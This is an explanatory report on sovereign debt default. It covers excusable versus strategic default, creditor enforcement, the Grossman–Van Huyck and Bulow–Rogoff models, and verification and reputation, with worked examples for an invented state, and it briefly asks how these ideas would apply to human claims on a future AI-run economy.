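# Excusable and Strategic Default in Sovereign Debt, and What They Imply for Human Claims on an AI Economy

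## What a sovereign default is, and why creditors forgive some of them

Sovereign debt is money a state owes. Governments borrow to build roads and dams, to cover a gap between taxes and spending, and to keep spending steady when a harvest fails or an export price falls. They borrow from banks, other governments and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and they sell bonds to investors at home and abroad. Sometimes they stop paying. *Sovereign Haircuts* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) covers 205 spells of default on private foreign creditors since 1815, which led to 327 renegotiated settlements.

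A company that stops paying its debts would end up in bankruptcy court, but no such court exists for states. Investors still lend to governments, governments mostly repay, and creditors who lose money in a default do not treat every default alike. Economists call a default excusable when a state pays less than the face amount in bad circumstances in which its creditors had expected to receive less. They call a default strategic (or opportunistic) when a state could pay but finds it advantageous not to.

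### What a state owes, and what its creditors can seize

A sovereign bond is a contract in which a state borrows a sum, the principal, and promises to repay it on a fixed date and to pay interest at set intervals until then. The contract also lists "events of default", the breaches that entitle bondholders to act. The main one is non-payment, usually after a grace period. *Sovereign Default*, by Ams, Baqir and colleagues, reproduces clauses from several recent bonds. Ghana's 2014 bond allowed 15 days for late principal and 30 for late interest, while Italy's 2013 bond allowed 30 days for either. After the grace period, bondholders can demand immediate repayment of the whole debt, though many contracts require holders of a quarter of the principal to join the demand. The payment clauses in these samples make no exception for a drought, a slump or a war.

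If a company breaks such a contract, a court can make it hand over assets, reorganise it or close it down. The same contract is much harder to enforce against a state. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* (Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer, 2009) explains that a state keeps few of its assets abroad and cannot credibly promise to surrender the ones at home. The law also protects some of its assets abroad. Until the middle of the twentieth century, sovereign immunity barred creditors from suing a state in a foreign court without its consent. The United States narrowed that immunity by statute for commercial dealings in 1976, and the United Kingdom did the same in 1978. Courts have since treated bond sales as commercial dealings, and most bond contracts waive whatever immunity remains.

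A creditor can therefore win a judgment against a state fairly easily today, but collecting on it is harder. Central bank reserves, often a state's largest pool of money abroad, generally remain immune from seizure. After Argentina stopped paying in 2001, creditors filed almost 140 lawsuits within three years, and one of them won a judgment for $725 million. Creditors then tried to seize diplomatic premises, the American accounts of the Argentine postal service and $105 million of central bank reserves in New York, but the courts refused every request.

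Some creditors have done better by obstructing payments than by seizing property. Elliott Associates, an investment fund, bought Peruvian debt at a large discount and refused the settlement that other creditors accepted. It then persuaded a Brussels court to hold up the interest Peru was about to pay those creditors, and Peru settled for a reported $56.3 million. Belgium later changed its law to protect such payments. A US court blocked Argentina's interest payments to bondholders who had accepted a settlement, and about fifteen years after the default the government paid the remaining litigants more than $10 billion. Such suits have become common. The Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, describes a set of 158 cases brought by private creditors in American and British courts against 34 defaulting states between 1976 and 2010. *Sovereign defaults in court* (Schumacher, Trebesch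 and Enderlein, 2018) concludes from these cases that litigation has raised the cost of default.

So courts have some power over a state, but no court can take charge of its finances, decide how much it can afford to repay, cancel the rest for all creditors together and enforce what remains. In 2001 Anne Krueger, then the IMF's second-in-command, proposed a legal framework for restructuring state debts. The proposal failed, and its main effect was wider use of "collective action clauses", which let a large majority of bondholders accept new terms on behalf of everyone.

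### Default, restructuring and haircut

Default is hard to define because a breach of contract and a loss to creditors do not always occur together. In July 1998 Venezuela paid interest on a bond a week late, explaining that the official who signed the cheques had been away. The contract allowed no grace period, so this was a breach, but Ams and colleagues would class it as a "technical" default. In March 2012 Greece missed no payment and broke no contract, yet its creditors took deep losses when the government exchanged its old bonds for new ones. Ams and colleagues call this a "substantive" default. They reserve "contractual" default for a breach that outside judges such as rating agencies also count as default, typically a payment more than 30 days late.

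After a missed payment, the government and its creditors mostly bargain. The government may announce a moratorium, which suspends some or all payments, as Mexico did in 1982. It then seeks a restructuring, in which creditors exchange their old claims for new ones with a smaller principal, lower interest or later payment dates. In the 1980s, a committee of the main lending banks negotiated for the creditors. Since the 1990s, governments have usually consulted bondholders informally and then made them a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

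The haircut is the share of the claim's value that creditors lose in this exchange. An investor who exchanges a claim worth $100 for a new bond worth $55 takes a 45 per cent haircut, which is close to the average that Graf von Luckner and colleagues found over two centuries. Haircuts vary greatly. Panizza and colleagues report losses of about 75 per cent in Argentina's 2005 restructuring and about 13 per cent in Uruguay's 2003 restructuring. Graf von Luckner and colleagues report that wars, revolutions and the break-up of empires have brought the deepest haircuts.

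Lawyers use "repudiation" for a state's outright rejection of its obligation to pay, as when Ecuador declared two of its bonds illegitimate in 2008. In the economic theory of excusable default, the word also covers a state's paying less than creditors expected it to pay in the circumstances that arose. The rest of this report uses the broader meaning.

### Why states repay at all

If creditors can seize so little, it is not obvious why a state repays them, or why anyone lends to it. One standard answer from economists is that the state fears losing future credit. Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, describe a country that borrows when its crops fail and repays when harvests are good. If it refuses to repay, lenders turn it away the next time its crops fail. It will therefore repay as long as access to loans is worth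 more than the money it could keep, and lenders can limit their loans accordingly. The other standard answer is that the state fears direct sanctions. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, argue that creditors can use their own countries' courts and legislatures to disrupt a defaulter's trade, forcing it to ship goods by roundabout routes and do without short-term trade credit. They cite an estimate by Peruvian officials that evading such sanctions after a total default would cost Peru 10 to 15 per cent of the value of its trade.

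Neither answer is fully convincing. Permanently shutting a country out of the loan market also loses the lenders business, and after a default both sides would gain from resuming lending. A government that foresees this has less reason to fear exclusion. Bulow and Rogoff also object to the credit answer because a defaulter could use the cash it had set aside for its creditors to buy insurance against bad years, paying in advance, and would then no longer need the loans. Their own answer has a similar weakness, since creditors may hesitate to impose sanctions that hurt themselves as well as the debtor.

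Panizza and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2009 and found only limited support for either explanation. They found more support for a third, the damage that default does to the debtor's own economy. A default may cut local firms off from the credit they need to buy imported inputs, or convince investors that the economy is weaker than they had thought. Unlike the penalties in the two standard explanations, this damage does not depend on creditors deciding to punish the debtor.

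### When creditors excuse a default

Grossman and Van Huyck (1985), in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, began from three facts about the historical record:

- Defaults come in identifiably bad times.
- They are usually partial, so that creditors still receive something.
- The defaulting state is often able to borrow again soon afterwards.

Later research has qualified the first of these findings, but together they are hard to reconcile with the view that default is simply a breach that lenders punish, because lenders who saw it that way would be unlikely to lend again so soon.

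Grossman and Van Huyck's explanation is that lenders never expected full payment in all circumstances. On this view, a government bond promises a fixed sum on paper, but both sides understand that the real payment will depend on the "state of the world", the economists' term for the circumstances that hold when payment falls due. The loan then doubles as insurance. An ordinary insurer pays after a disaster, once it has checked the claim, whereas lenders pay beforehand by making the loan, and the government collects on its insurance by repaying less if disaster comes. This suits a large borrower with many small, anonymous lenders, because it could hardly collect compensation from them after a bad year.

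Suppose Orvania, an invented farming state, borrows $100 million for one year. Four years in five bring a good harvest and the fifth brings drought. Lenders could earn 5 per cent elsewhere without risk, so they need to get back $105 million on average. Orvania promises to repay $115 million, but everyone in the market understands that it will pay only $65 million in a drought. Four payments of $115 million and one of $65 million average $105 million. Lenders can forgive the missing $50 million and lend again mainly because they have already charged for that loss through the high interest they collect in good years.

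Now suppose the drought comes and Orvania pays $65 million. It has broken its contract, and a bondholder could sue. But this is an excusable default, because the lenders have received what they expected and have no reason to change their view of Orvania as a borrower.

Suppose instead that the harvest is a record, the treasury is full, and Orvania again pays $65 million. The government has breached the same clause and fallen short by the same $50 million, but this time the default is strategic. Lenders had counted on $115 million in good years to make up for smaller payments in droughts. If they cannot rely on it, they will not lend on the old terms, or perhaps at all. Orvania also has the most to gain by not paying in a boom, because it owes the most then. For this reason, the temptation to repudiate in Grossman and Van Huyck's formal model is greatest in the good state of the world.

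Real hardship does not excuse everything, either. If Orvania had paid nothing in the drought year, its lenders would have received $65 million less than they expected, and in Grossman and Van Huyck's terms it would have repudiated its debt even though the drought was real. Hardship excuses a particular shortfall in a particular state of the world, so lenders have to be able to see which state has occurred. They also need to know how much of the hardship is due to bad luck, because a drought does more harm in a country whose government has neglected irrigation.

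A default can be excusable even if the state could have paid, so the distinction between excusable and strategic default differs from the one between a state that cannot pay and a state that will not. Even in the drought, Orvania could probably have found $115 million by cutting food imports or selling public land, though its people would have suffered terribly. Eaton and Gersovitz observe that unless a debt exceeds all the foreign exchange a country could conceivably raise, failing to pay it is a decision to use the money at home. Bulow and Rogoff go further, arguing that ability to pay is never the issue. They note that only Chile, among the major Latin American debtors of the 1980s, owed as much as one year's national product, and that a country could repay such a sum over a long enough period if it had the political will. Panizza and colleagues conclude that most defaults are both chosen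 and excusable. Because states are rarely unable to pay in the strict sense, a creditor who excused only inability would excuse almost no defaults.

The understanding between Orvania and its lenders is tacit and appears nowhere in the bond, so its standing in court is uncertain, as Costa Rica found in the 1980s. Costa Rica suspended payments to a group of 39 banks in 1981 and later agreed new terms with all but one, which sued. In 1984 a US appeals court sided with Costa Rica and compared its conduct to that of a company reorganising under bankruptcy law. The US Department of Justice objected, and in 1985 the same court reversed itself and held that the obligation to pay remained valid and enforceable. Creditors may excuse a default that the contract does not, but they are free to change their minds, and those who never shared the understanding can sue for the full amount. The alternative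 is a bond that specifies how much payments fall when a stated measure, such as national output, falls. Repayment is state-contingent under both arrangements, but a written term makes the reduced payment lawful, so a country that makes it has not defaulted.

So far, states are the only large debtors to have been in this position, but others may follow. Suppose that AI systems come to produce most of an economy's output and make most of its decisions, which we might call an AI order. Many people might then live on standing rights to payments from it, such as a dividend, a pension or a share of output. These human claims would make them creditors, again with no court to enforce what they are owed. Could the AI order plead hardship and pay them less? How would they have to draft their claims to hold up against that plea?

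## How much relief a debtor beyond the courts can be given

Orvania's lenders could excuse a $50 million shortfall in a drought because they had charged for it in the good years. How much they can excuse therefore depends on how much Orvania will pay in good years, when it can afford to pay but no court can force it to. Grossman and Van Huyck built a model for calculating this amount. Its most disputed part is the penalty for cheating, which some economists think would deter nobody.

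### A loan that doubles as insurance

The model has one sovereign and many competing lenders, and it runs over infinitely many years. Each year the sovereign receives an income, z, which varies randomly between a good state and a worst state with known probabilities. This income can be national income or a ruler's revenue after the spending needed to stay in power. In the second case, a foreign threat or unrest at home counts as a bad state, just as a drought does. Everyone can see which state has occurred, an assumption the next section drops.

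The sovereign is risk-averse, meaning an extra dollar is worth more to it in a bad year than in a good one. The lenders are risk-neutral and care only about their average return, so they can take on the sovereign's risk without being worse off.

They do this by lending an amount b at the start of the year. The sovereign invests the money in domestic projects as long as they earn more than the market interest rate, r, and puts the rest in safe assets that earn r. At the end of the year it repays R(z), which depends on its income and cannot be negative, because the sovereign cannot make its lenders pay it after a bad harvest.

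Two requirements determine the repayment schedule. Because the lenders compete, they must break even, so the average repayment has to equal what they could have earned elsewhere:

average of R(z) = (1 + r)b

The sovereign, for its part, wants to be able to spend the same amount every year, so its repayment must rise and fall one for one with its income. Only one schedule meets both requirements. Writing z̄ for average income, it is:

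R(z) = z − z̄ + (1 + r)b

Under the formula, the sovereign repays the loan with interest, plus any income above the average or minus any shortfall below it. Suppose Orvania's income is $100 million in a good year and $50 million in a drought, and one year in five is a drought. Its average income is then $90 million. On a loan of $100 million at 5 per cent, it repays $115 million in a good year and $65 million in a drought, the figures used in the previous section.

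A sovereign that borrows only for insurance needs a smaller loan. A loan of (z̄ − worst z)/(1 + r) is just large enough for lenders to cover the whole gap between average income and the worst income by forgoing repayment. With a loan of this size, the sovereign defaults totally in the worst state and partially in milder bad states. A sovereign with profitable projects that need more money will borrow more.

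Without the projects, Orvania borrows only for insurance. It borrows about $38 million (40/1.05) and holds the money in safe assets, which grow to $40 million by the end of the year. In a good year, Orvania has $140 million (100 + 40), repays $50 million and spends $90 million. In a drought, it has $90 million (50 + 40), repays nothing and spends all of it. The lenders receive $50 million in four years out of five, an average of $40 million a year, so they break even. The bond would carry an interest rate of about 31 per cent, nearly all of which compensates the lenders for droughts, when they receive nothing.

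### Why the sovereign keeps to the schedule

If Orvania could make promises it could not break, it would get this full insurance and spend 90 every year. But no one can force a sovereign to keep its promises.

Suppose Orvania decides each year what to pay without considering how its choice affects lenders' expectations. It will gain by paying nothing, whatever the harvest. Lenders can foresee this, so they lend nothing. Orvania spends 100 in good years and 50 in droughts, and is worse off than it would have been under a promise it could keep.

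Reputation offers a way out. In the model's main case, lenders expect Orvania to follow the schedule for as long as it has always done so. After a single breach they expect nothing from it and never lend to it again. Paying zero in a drought is no breach, because the schedule calls for zero. Orvania will honour the full-insurance schedule if, in every state, what it would gain by keeping this year's payment is no greater than the present value of the insurance it would lose:

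u(c + R(z)) − u(c) ≤ [u(c) − average of u(z)] / δ

Here u measures the value of spending to the sovereign, c is its steady spending under the schedule, and δ is the yearly rate at which it discounts the future. Dividing by δ gives the present value of a loss that recurs every year, starting next year.

Let u be the natural logarithm, a common way to represent risk aversion. If Orvania repudiates in a good year, it spends 140 instead of 90, a gain of ln(140/90), or 0.442. From then on it has no insurance, so its average utility falls from ln 90, which is 4.500, to 4.467. This loss of 0.033 a year is about as bad as a permanent spending cut of 3 per cent. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the lost insurance is worth 0.033/0.05, or about 0.67, which is more than the gain from repudiating, so Orvania pays. It repudiates if the discount rate is above about 7.5 per cent.

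Orvania has no reason to breach in a drought, because it then owes nothing. As its income rises, so does the repayment it could keep by breaching, while the loss of future insurance is the same whatever today's harvest. An extra dollar is also worth as much to Orvania in a boom as in any other state, because under full insurance it would have spent 90 in every state. The temptation to breach is therefore greatest in the best year, and if Orvania will honour the schedule then, it will honour it in every year.

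At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the lost insurance is worth only 0.33, less than the 0.442 that Orvania would gain by cheating. Lenders who foresee this still lend, but they cut the good-year repayment to about 33, the most Orvania is willing to make, and reduce the loan to match. A four-in-five chance of receiving 33 yields about 26 on average, which supports a loan of about 25.

| Arrangement (millions of dollars) | Loan | Repaid, good year | Repaid, drought | Spent, good year | Spent, drought |
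|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lending | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Full insurance (discount rate up to 7.5%) | 38 | 50 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Reduced insurance (discount rate 10%) | 25 | 33 | 0 | 93 | 76 |

This mistrust hurts Orvania mainly in drought years. It raises spending by 3 in good years and lowers it by 14 in droughts, although nobody doubts that the droughts are real. A debtor less trusted to pay in a boom gets less relief in a slump, because the boom payments fund the relief. In this example, no loan of any size is possible once the discount rate passes about 16 per cent.

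Patience raises the ceiling on relief, and so do greater aversion to risk, more variable income and better domestic uses for the loan, because they all make continued borrowing worth more to the debtor. The variability of income matters a great deal. If a drought reduced Orvania's income only to 80, Orvania would honour full insurance only if its discount rate were below about 2 per cent, because protection against so mild a risk is worth little. The mechanism therefore works best for debtors who suffer badly in bad years. This report considers later whether an AI order would be one of them.

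The model makes some generous assumptions. It excludes defaulters from credit for life, a harsher penalty than most have suffered. Grossman and Van Huyck reply that letting a defaulter recover its reputation has the same effect as raising its discount rate, which means that a shorter exclusion supports less debt. They also assume that the reputation belongs to the state rather than its ministers, and that the state chooses and removes its rulers accordingly. But a finance minister who expects to be out of office next year may discount the future at far more than 16 per cent. Finally, the model's sovereign invests the loan as planned, whereas Grossman and Van Huyck acknowledge that a real government may be tempted to spend it.

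### The defaulter who buys insurance elsewhere

The more damaging objection, mentioned in the previous section, is that a defaulter can pay for its insurance in advance. *Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff 1988) develops this argument in full. Even a country that can never borrow again can hold foreign bank deposits and treasury bills, or buy a contract today that pays out next year if the harvest fails. The insurer doesn't have to trust the country, because it has already been paid.

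In any good year, Orvania could keep the 50 it owes and spend 9.5 of it on a policy that pays 50 if there is a drought next year. The price is fair, since a one in five chance of receiving 50 is worth 10 next year and about 9.5 today. Orvania then buys the same policy every year. It has 100 − 9.5 to spend after a good harvest and 50 + 50 − 9.5 after a drought, which is 90.5 in both cases, compared with 90 if it had honoured its debt. The extra half a million is the interest on the premium it pays in advance. Orvania also spends about 130 in the year it defaults. Repudiation is now better at every discount rate, so lenders who understand this will not lend the 38.

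A smaller loan does not solve the problem. Bulow and Rogoff prove that no positive amount of debt can survive on reputation alone, in an argument that runs as follows:

1. Let W be the market value of a claim to all the country's future income, which they assume to be finite, and let D be the value of all the repayments that lenders expect. D cannot exceed W, so there is some smallest fraction k for which D never exceeds kW.
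2. Take a date on which the debt has come up to this limit, or close to it. The country stops paying its lenders and puts the money, or less, into prepaid contracts. It chooses contracts that will pay it kW − D next year, the gap between the limit and what its debt would have been.
3. That gap is never negative, so the contracts never require the country to pay anything afterwards. Any investor will therefore sell them, whatever the country's record.
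4. By renewing the contracts each year, the country spends what it would have paid its lenders, less a fraction k of its income. It is better off every year unless k is zero.
5. Lenders know that a country in this position would default, so k must be zero and there can be no debt.

The proof requires only that the country prefers more to less. Greater patience or risk aversion therefore makes no difference, though either raised the ceiling in Grossman and Van Huyck's model.

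Cole and Kehoe (1997), in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review*, give a simpler version. A government borrows 1 every second year to fund a project and repays 1.05 a year later. Suppose it defaults once and saves 0.95 of the 1.05 it owes. By the time the project next needs funding, the 0.95 has grown to 1. The government never needs to borrow again, and saving 0.95 each time costs it less than repaying 1.05.

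Bulow and Rogoff conclude that loans to small countries must rest on lenders' power to impose direct penalties, such as obstructing trade or seizing assets abroad. They also prove that a country can then borrow up to the present value of those penalties, and that a good repayment record doesn't raise this limit. So persuading lenders to forgive part of a debt doesn't reduce what the country can borrow later. They suggest testing the theory by looking at which courts lenders accept. Lenders should insist on courts in the main creditor countries if legal rights secure repayment, but should be as willing to use the debtor's courts as their own if reputation does.

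If they are right, a threat to stop lending cannot enforce creditors' distinction between excusable and strategic default. Creditors would need some other way to penalize a debtor they judge to be cheating.

### What it takes to answer the objection

The argument requires that defaulters be able to buy insurance. Grossman and Han (1999), in *Sovereign debt and consumption smoothing*, doubt that they can, because standard policies against low national income do not seem to exist. Bulow and Rogoff had anticipated this objection, arguing that a country can hedge commodity prices on world markets and that even weather is often correlated across countries, so a well-chosen portfolio could come close to such a policy.

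Grossman and Han assume that a country that defaults can still save but cannot buy insurance. The result depends on how the country had been using its debt. In one arrangement, it borrows more in bad years and always repays in full. Once it reaches its debt ceiling, it can spend more than its income only after paying down some debt. If it defaults, it is in the same position, because it can spend more than its income only after saving. Default therefore frees the country from its debt without making its spending any less flexible, so lenders will not lend.

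In the other arrangement, Grossman and Van Huyck's, the country repays less in bad years. Savings are a poor substitute, because a run of droughts can exhaust any fund, while the excuse is available in every drought. The country therefore loses something by defaulting, and some debt can be sustained. On these assumptions excusable default is what makes the debt possible, because the debtor would have no reason to honour a debt that allowed no excuses. Still, a debtor that can save has less to lose than one that cannot, so the ceiling for Orvania would be lower than in the table. A deep market in claims on national output would lower it further, since a defaulter could use that market to insure itself.

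In *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (1998), Kletzer and Wright instead question whether the insurer would keep its promise. Bulow and Rogoff's defaulter pays in advance and relies on a foreign court to make the insurer pay out. Kletzer and Wright assume there is no such court, so lenders and borrowers both pay only when it is in their interest. If a borrower misses a payment, its lender stops paying too, until the borrower makes a payment large enough to give the lender the gains from resuming. The lender has no reason to waive this penalty because it profits from it. If a rival lender helps the borrower during the stoppage, the original lender makes it profitable for the borrower to cheat the rival, so rivals expect to be cheated and stay away.

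Kletzer and Wright note that medieval Maghribi traders punished cheats in a similar way, and that the model fits the long history of repeatedly renegotiated sovereign loans. But in the model, the borrower cannot store its income, and no one holding its money is bound to return it. These assumptions are hard to reconcile with the fact that states keep deposits and securities in foreign financial centres and generally get their money back.

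Cole and Kehoe concede that a reputation among lenders cannot support debt by itself, but they deny that direct penalties are the only alternative. A government also deals with workers, suppliers, oil companies and allies, and some of them may stop trusting it when it defaults. In their model, the government pays its workers only after they have done the work. If it cheats its lenders, the workers refuse to work for it again. The government therefore pays both its debts and its wages as long as together they are worth less to it than all its future gains from employing people.

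This requires a relationship whose benefits last. A joint project to build a single space station would not be enough, because its value eventually runs out and the government then has no reason to repay. The workers must also care how the government treats its bankers, and the model has another equilibrium in which they don't care and nobody lends. Cole and Kehoe show elsewhere that the workers will care if people think there is a small chance that the government is honest by nature, because breaching any contract then proves that it is not. Bulow and Rogoff had already accepted that a default might set off a trade war, and they counted the resulting losses as a direct penalty, so the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

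The last reply concerns interest rates. Bulow and Rogoff assume that a country's future income has a finite market value, which fails if interest rates are low enough relative to growth. Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2009) show that a borrower can then keep rolling its debt over, which can sustain lending even if the only penalty for default is losing future credit. The result is fragile, however, because Martins-da-Rocha, Phan and Vailakis (2017) add a loss of output after default and find that, as long as the loss stays above some minimum, interest rates must be too high for such rollover. The debt limit is then exactly the present value of the output that a default would destroy.

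The low-interest case gives little assurance to someone judging a claim on a sovereign, because rates can rise after the claim is written. The other replies work only if the debtor would lose something by defaulting that it cannot buy elsewhere for cash, such as insurance that is not sold on any market or the trust of people other than its lenders.

### How much debt each assumption supports

*Optimal Sovereign Debt under Excusable Default* (Collard, Habib and Rochet, 2015) uses a model calibrated to American data for 1955 to 2014 to compare a government that pays whenever it can raise the money with one that defaults whenever defaulting costs less than paying. In the model, the first government chooses a debt of about 85 per cent of GDP and the second chooses 2.7 per cent.

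Lenders to the strategic government have to consider what a default would cost it. In the model, the government loses 2 per cent of output for as long as it is shut out of credit markets. It has a 73 per cent chance of regaining access each year, so it can expect to be shut out for about sixteen months. The expected loss is therefore 2.7 per cent of one year's GDP, which is almost exactly the debt that the model supports. Losing the insurance that borrowing provides adds little to this loss, because American output is very steady.

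If a government pays whenever it can, its lenders need only estimate how much it could raise. Collard and colleagues assume that it can run a budget surplus, before interest, of up to 5 per cent of GDP and refinance whatever debt the surplus does not cover. Since growth is about as high as the interest rate in their data, a modest surplus can support a large debt. The government would run out of money only if output fell by more than about 4 per cent in a single year, which is so unlikely that lenders charge almost nothing for the risk. The debt it can support depends heavily on the largest surplus it can run, and is about 40 per cent of GDP if that surplus is 2.5 per cent and about 170 per cent if it is 10 per cent.

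Collard and colleagues calculate that a strategic government could borrow on the same scale only if default cost 49.5 per cent of GDP for each year of exclusion from credit, or if the chance of regaining access fell to 2.3 per cent a year, which implies an average exclusion of more than forty years. They consider both conditions unreasonable and take this as partial support for their view that governments do their utmost to pay.

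*Public Debt under Excusable Default* (Collard, Habib and Rochet, 2016) warns that the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 85 per cent is total public debt and the 2.7 per cent is foreign debt only. That difference is too small to explain the gap, since foreigners hold slightly less than half of American public debt. Other models of strategic default produce figures higher than 2.7 per cent, up to 38 per cent of GDP in one that the paper cites. The 85 per cent figure also depends on which risks the model includes. It falls to 70 per cent in the 2015 version, which allows for rare collapses in growth; without them, the government would default about once in six centuries.

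A larger difficulty is that Collard and colleagues take the word "excusable" from Grossman and Van Huyck but apply it only to a government that cannot pay. Grossman and Van Huyck's sovereign pays less in a drought, even if it could have found the money, because its lenders agreed to bear that risk. In Collard and colleagues' calibrated model, lenders agree to bear very little risk. A government that defaults pays them nothing and its leaders lose office for good, so they try hard to avoid default. In *Sovereign Debt Sustainability with Involuntary Default*, Collard, Habib and colleagues (2024) call the same behaviour "involuntary" default, which describes it better.

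This result does not depend on reputation with lenders. The government in the 2015 model has only a 60 per cent chance of staying in power each year, and it values the next year at about 59 per cent of the current one. In the Orvania example, a debtor that impatient could not borrow at all. In the 2015 model it can borrow 85 per cent of GDP because default would end its leaders' careers. When Collard and colleagues gave the strategic government the same impatience and the same stake in output, its debt was lower than before, but of the same order of magnitude. The 85 per cent is therefore an estimate of how much lenders will advance to a debtor they believe will pay if it can, not of how much relief they could afford to give that debtor in a bad year.

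## What changes when creditors cannot see the hardship

Orvania's lenders can excuse a default caused by drought only if they know the drought happened. Grossman and Van Huyck assume that lenders know this, since they treat the state of the world as "distinguishable and verifiable". Real lenders often depend on the debtor for this information, and the debtor has a reason to mislead them.

Suppose only Orvania's government can see the harvest. It has borrowed $100 million on the same terms as before. After a good harvest, when it owes $115 million, it announces a drought and pays $65 million. Lenders see a payment that matches the announcement, so they have no breach to punish, and Orvania keeps $50 million. It can do the same every year, because the threat of exclusion from credit does not deter it if lenders cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

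Lenders can foresee this. If they expect $65 million whatever the harvest, they will lend only about $62 million (65/1.05). Because Orvania can plead hardship whenever it likes, it then owes the same amount in a drought as in a boom and loses its insurance against real hardship.

Sometimes creditors can see the hardship but cannot prove it in court. Bulow and Rogoff noted in 1989 that most debtor countries published no national accounts, and that a government could distort such accounts in ways that were hard to document. They suggest that the best contract may set the face value of the debt so high that the country partly defaults in all but the best years, leaving the two sides to bargain over what it will actually pay. That bargaining requires creditors to know what the country produces. Bulow and Rogoff assume they do, so the two sides in their model always settle at once. They expected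 that adding hidden information would help explain why real debtors suspend payments and real talks break down.

Creditors who cannot see the hardship can pay to investigate it, make every plea costly, or judge the debtor by its past conduct.

### Paying to check the plea

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked what contract a debtor and a creditor would write if only the debtor could see its income. The creditor can learn that income through an audit, which is always accurate but uses up some of the money. They agree in advance what the debtor will pay at each level of income and which levels call for an audit. Once the debtor learns its income, it decides whether to request an audit.

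A debtor that avoids an audit will pay the smallest amount that the contract allows without one. The contract must therefore set a single fixed payment, C, for every income level that is not audited. At income levels that call for an audit, the reduced payment plus the cost of the audit must be less than C, or the debtor would not request the audit. Townsend shows, under some further assumptions, that the best contract requires an audit only when income is below a cut-off. The debtor therefore pays C in ordinary years and pays less, after an audit, in bad years.

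Company debt works much like this. A firm pays a fixed amount unless it declares bankruptcy and lets outsiders examine its affairs. Under a similar contract, Orvania would owe $115 million unless inspectors confirmed a drought. The lenders would hear Orvania's claim of a drought but would not see the harvest until they had paid for an inspection. Orvania would gain nothing by lying, because the inspectors would find full granaries and it would still owe the $115 million.

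The cost of an audit determines how much relief the contract can offer. In one of Townsend's examples, an audit uses up a fixed share of the relief the debtor receives. If that share is zero, the parties audit at every level of income and the debtor is fully insured. As the share approaches one, the audits and the relief both disappear. In between, the share determines how bad a year must be before the debtor gets any relief.

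Auditing every plea is wasteful, however, and Townsend shows that the parties can do better by auditing at random. A debtor that is sure to be audited loses by lying, so the parties can lower the chance of an audit until it is just high enough to deter lying. The heavier the penalty for lying, the fewer audits they need, and with an unlimited penalty they could make audits extremely rare. He compares this to how governments time bank examinations and choose which tax returns to audit.

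In Townsend's model, a debtor hands over what it owes after an audit, but nothing forces a state to do so. Creditors who catch a state lying can at most end the relationship, so the state loses no more than the relationship was worth to it. Creditors therefore cannot make up for rare audits by threatening a harsher penalty.

Creditors also have to carry out the audits they have threatened. If the threat works, no debtor lies, so each audit costs money and confirms a plea of hardship that everyone already believed. Creditors will be tempted to skip the audits, and a debtor that expects them to do so will lie. Creditors therefore need to commit to auditing beforehand, for example by prepaying an outside verifier.

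### Punishing debtors who may be honest

If checking is impossible or too expensive, creditors can still discourage false pleas by penalizing every plea, including honest ones. This logic comes from the study of cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) considers firms that hold down their output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals are selling. If the price falls, demand may be weak or a rival may be cheating. Whenever the price drops below a set level, the firms compete at full strength for a time, which wipes out their extra profits.

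No firm sells more than it agreed to, because doing so would make a low price, and therefore a price war, more likely. But weak demand sometimes lowers the price too, and the firms then fight a price war although all of them have kept to the agreement. They cannot agree to overlook a low price because nobody had a reason to cheat, since without the threat of a price war every firm would have a reason to cheat.

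*International Lending with Moral Hazard and Risk of Repudiation* (Atkeson, 1991) reached a similar result for sovereign loans. In its model, lenders can see a country's output but not whether its government invested or spent the money it borrowed. A government can disguise spending as investment, for instance by overstaffing state projects or through fraud. Low output is more likely if the government has invested too little, but bad luck can also cause it, so lenders can never take low output as proof that the government underinvested.

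Under the best available contract, money flows out of the country when output is at its worst. In Orvania, by contrast, lenders take less in a drought. Atkeson (1987), in a working paper of the same title, explains that lenders impose this penalty while continuing to lend. They demand a repayment that is large compared with the new loan, up to the point where the country would do equally well by repudiating its debt. Net lending resumes only when output is high again.

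A government that expects this treatment invests as it promised, because investment reduces the risk of a bad result. When a bad result happens anyway, the lenders are therefore penalising a country that kept its promise. If they relented because they believed it had been unlucky, the government would have no reason to invest next time.

If lenders could see how borrowers used their funds, debt crises would not recur in this way. Atkeson cites a result by Worrall that a country whose payments vary with its output eventually achieves steady consumption, even if it is free to repudiate. Atkeson thought his model fitted the mid-1980s, when many debtor countries paid out more than they received in new loans although their output had fallen far below trend. The fit is only suggestive, because money would also have flowed out if lenders had lost confidence in those countries. The model also rules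 out Bulow and Rogoff's defaulter, who deposits the unpaid money elsewhere, because it assumes that unpaid lenders can seize any such deposit.

The freedom to repudiate also limits this penalty. *North-South Lending with Moral Hazard and Repudiation Risk* shows that the strongest incentive to invest would come from a contract that gave lenders everything available after a poor result. A sovereign would default rather than pay that much, so lenders have to settle for a weaker penalty. The borrower then has less reason to invest, and lenders lend less. The country's investment and output fall.

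The lenders in Atkeson's model measure output perfectly but cannot tell how much of the damage in a bad year the government caused, so better output statistics would not solve their problem. Creditors would do better to tie relief to something the government cannot influence, such as rainfall.

### Judging the debtor by its conduct

Creditors can also try to work out what type of government they are lending to. *Resumption of Lending in a Reputational Model of Sovereign Debt* (Cole, Dow and English, 1989) describes a stable type, which expects to remain in power and values future credit, and an unstable type, which expects to fall soon and cares much less about what happens later. Lenders can see defaults, but not which type is in power or when one replaces the other.

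In one equilibrium of this model, stable governments repay to keep their access to credit, while unstable ones are too short-sighted to find that worthwhile, so they borrow all they can and default. A default therefore shows lenders that the government is unstable, and they stop lending. As time passes, it becomes more likely that a stable government has taken over, and lenders return once that is likely enough.

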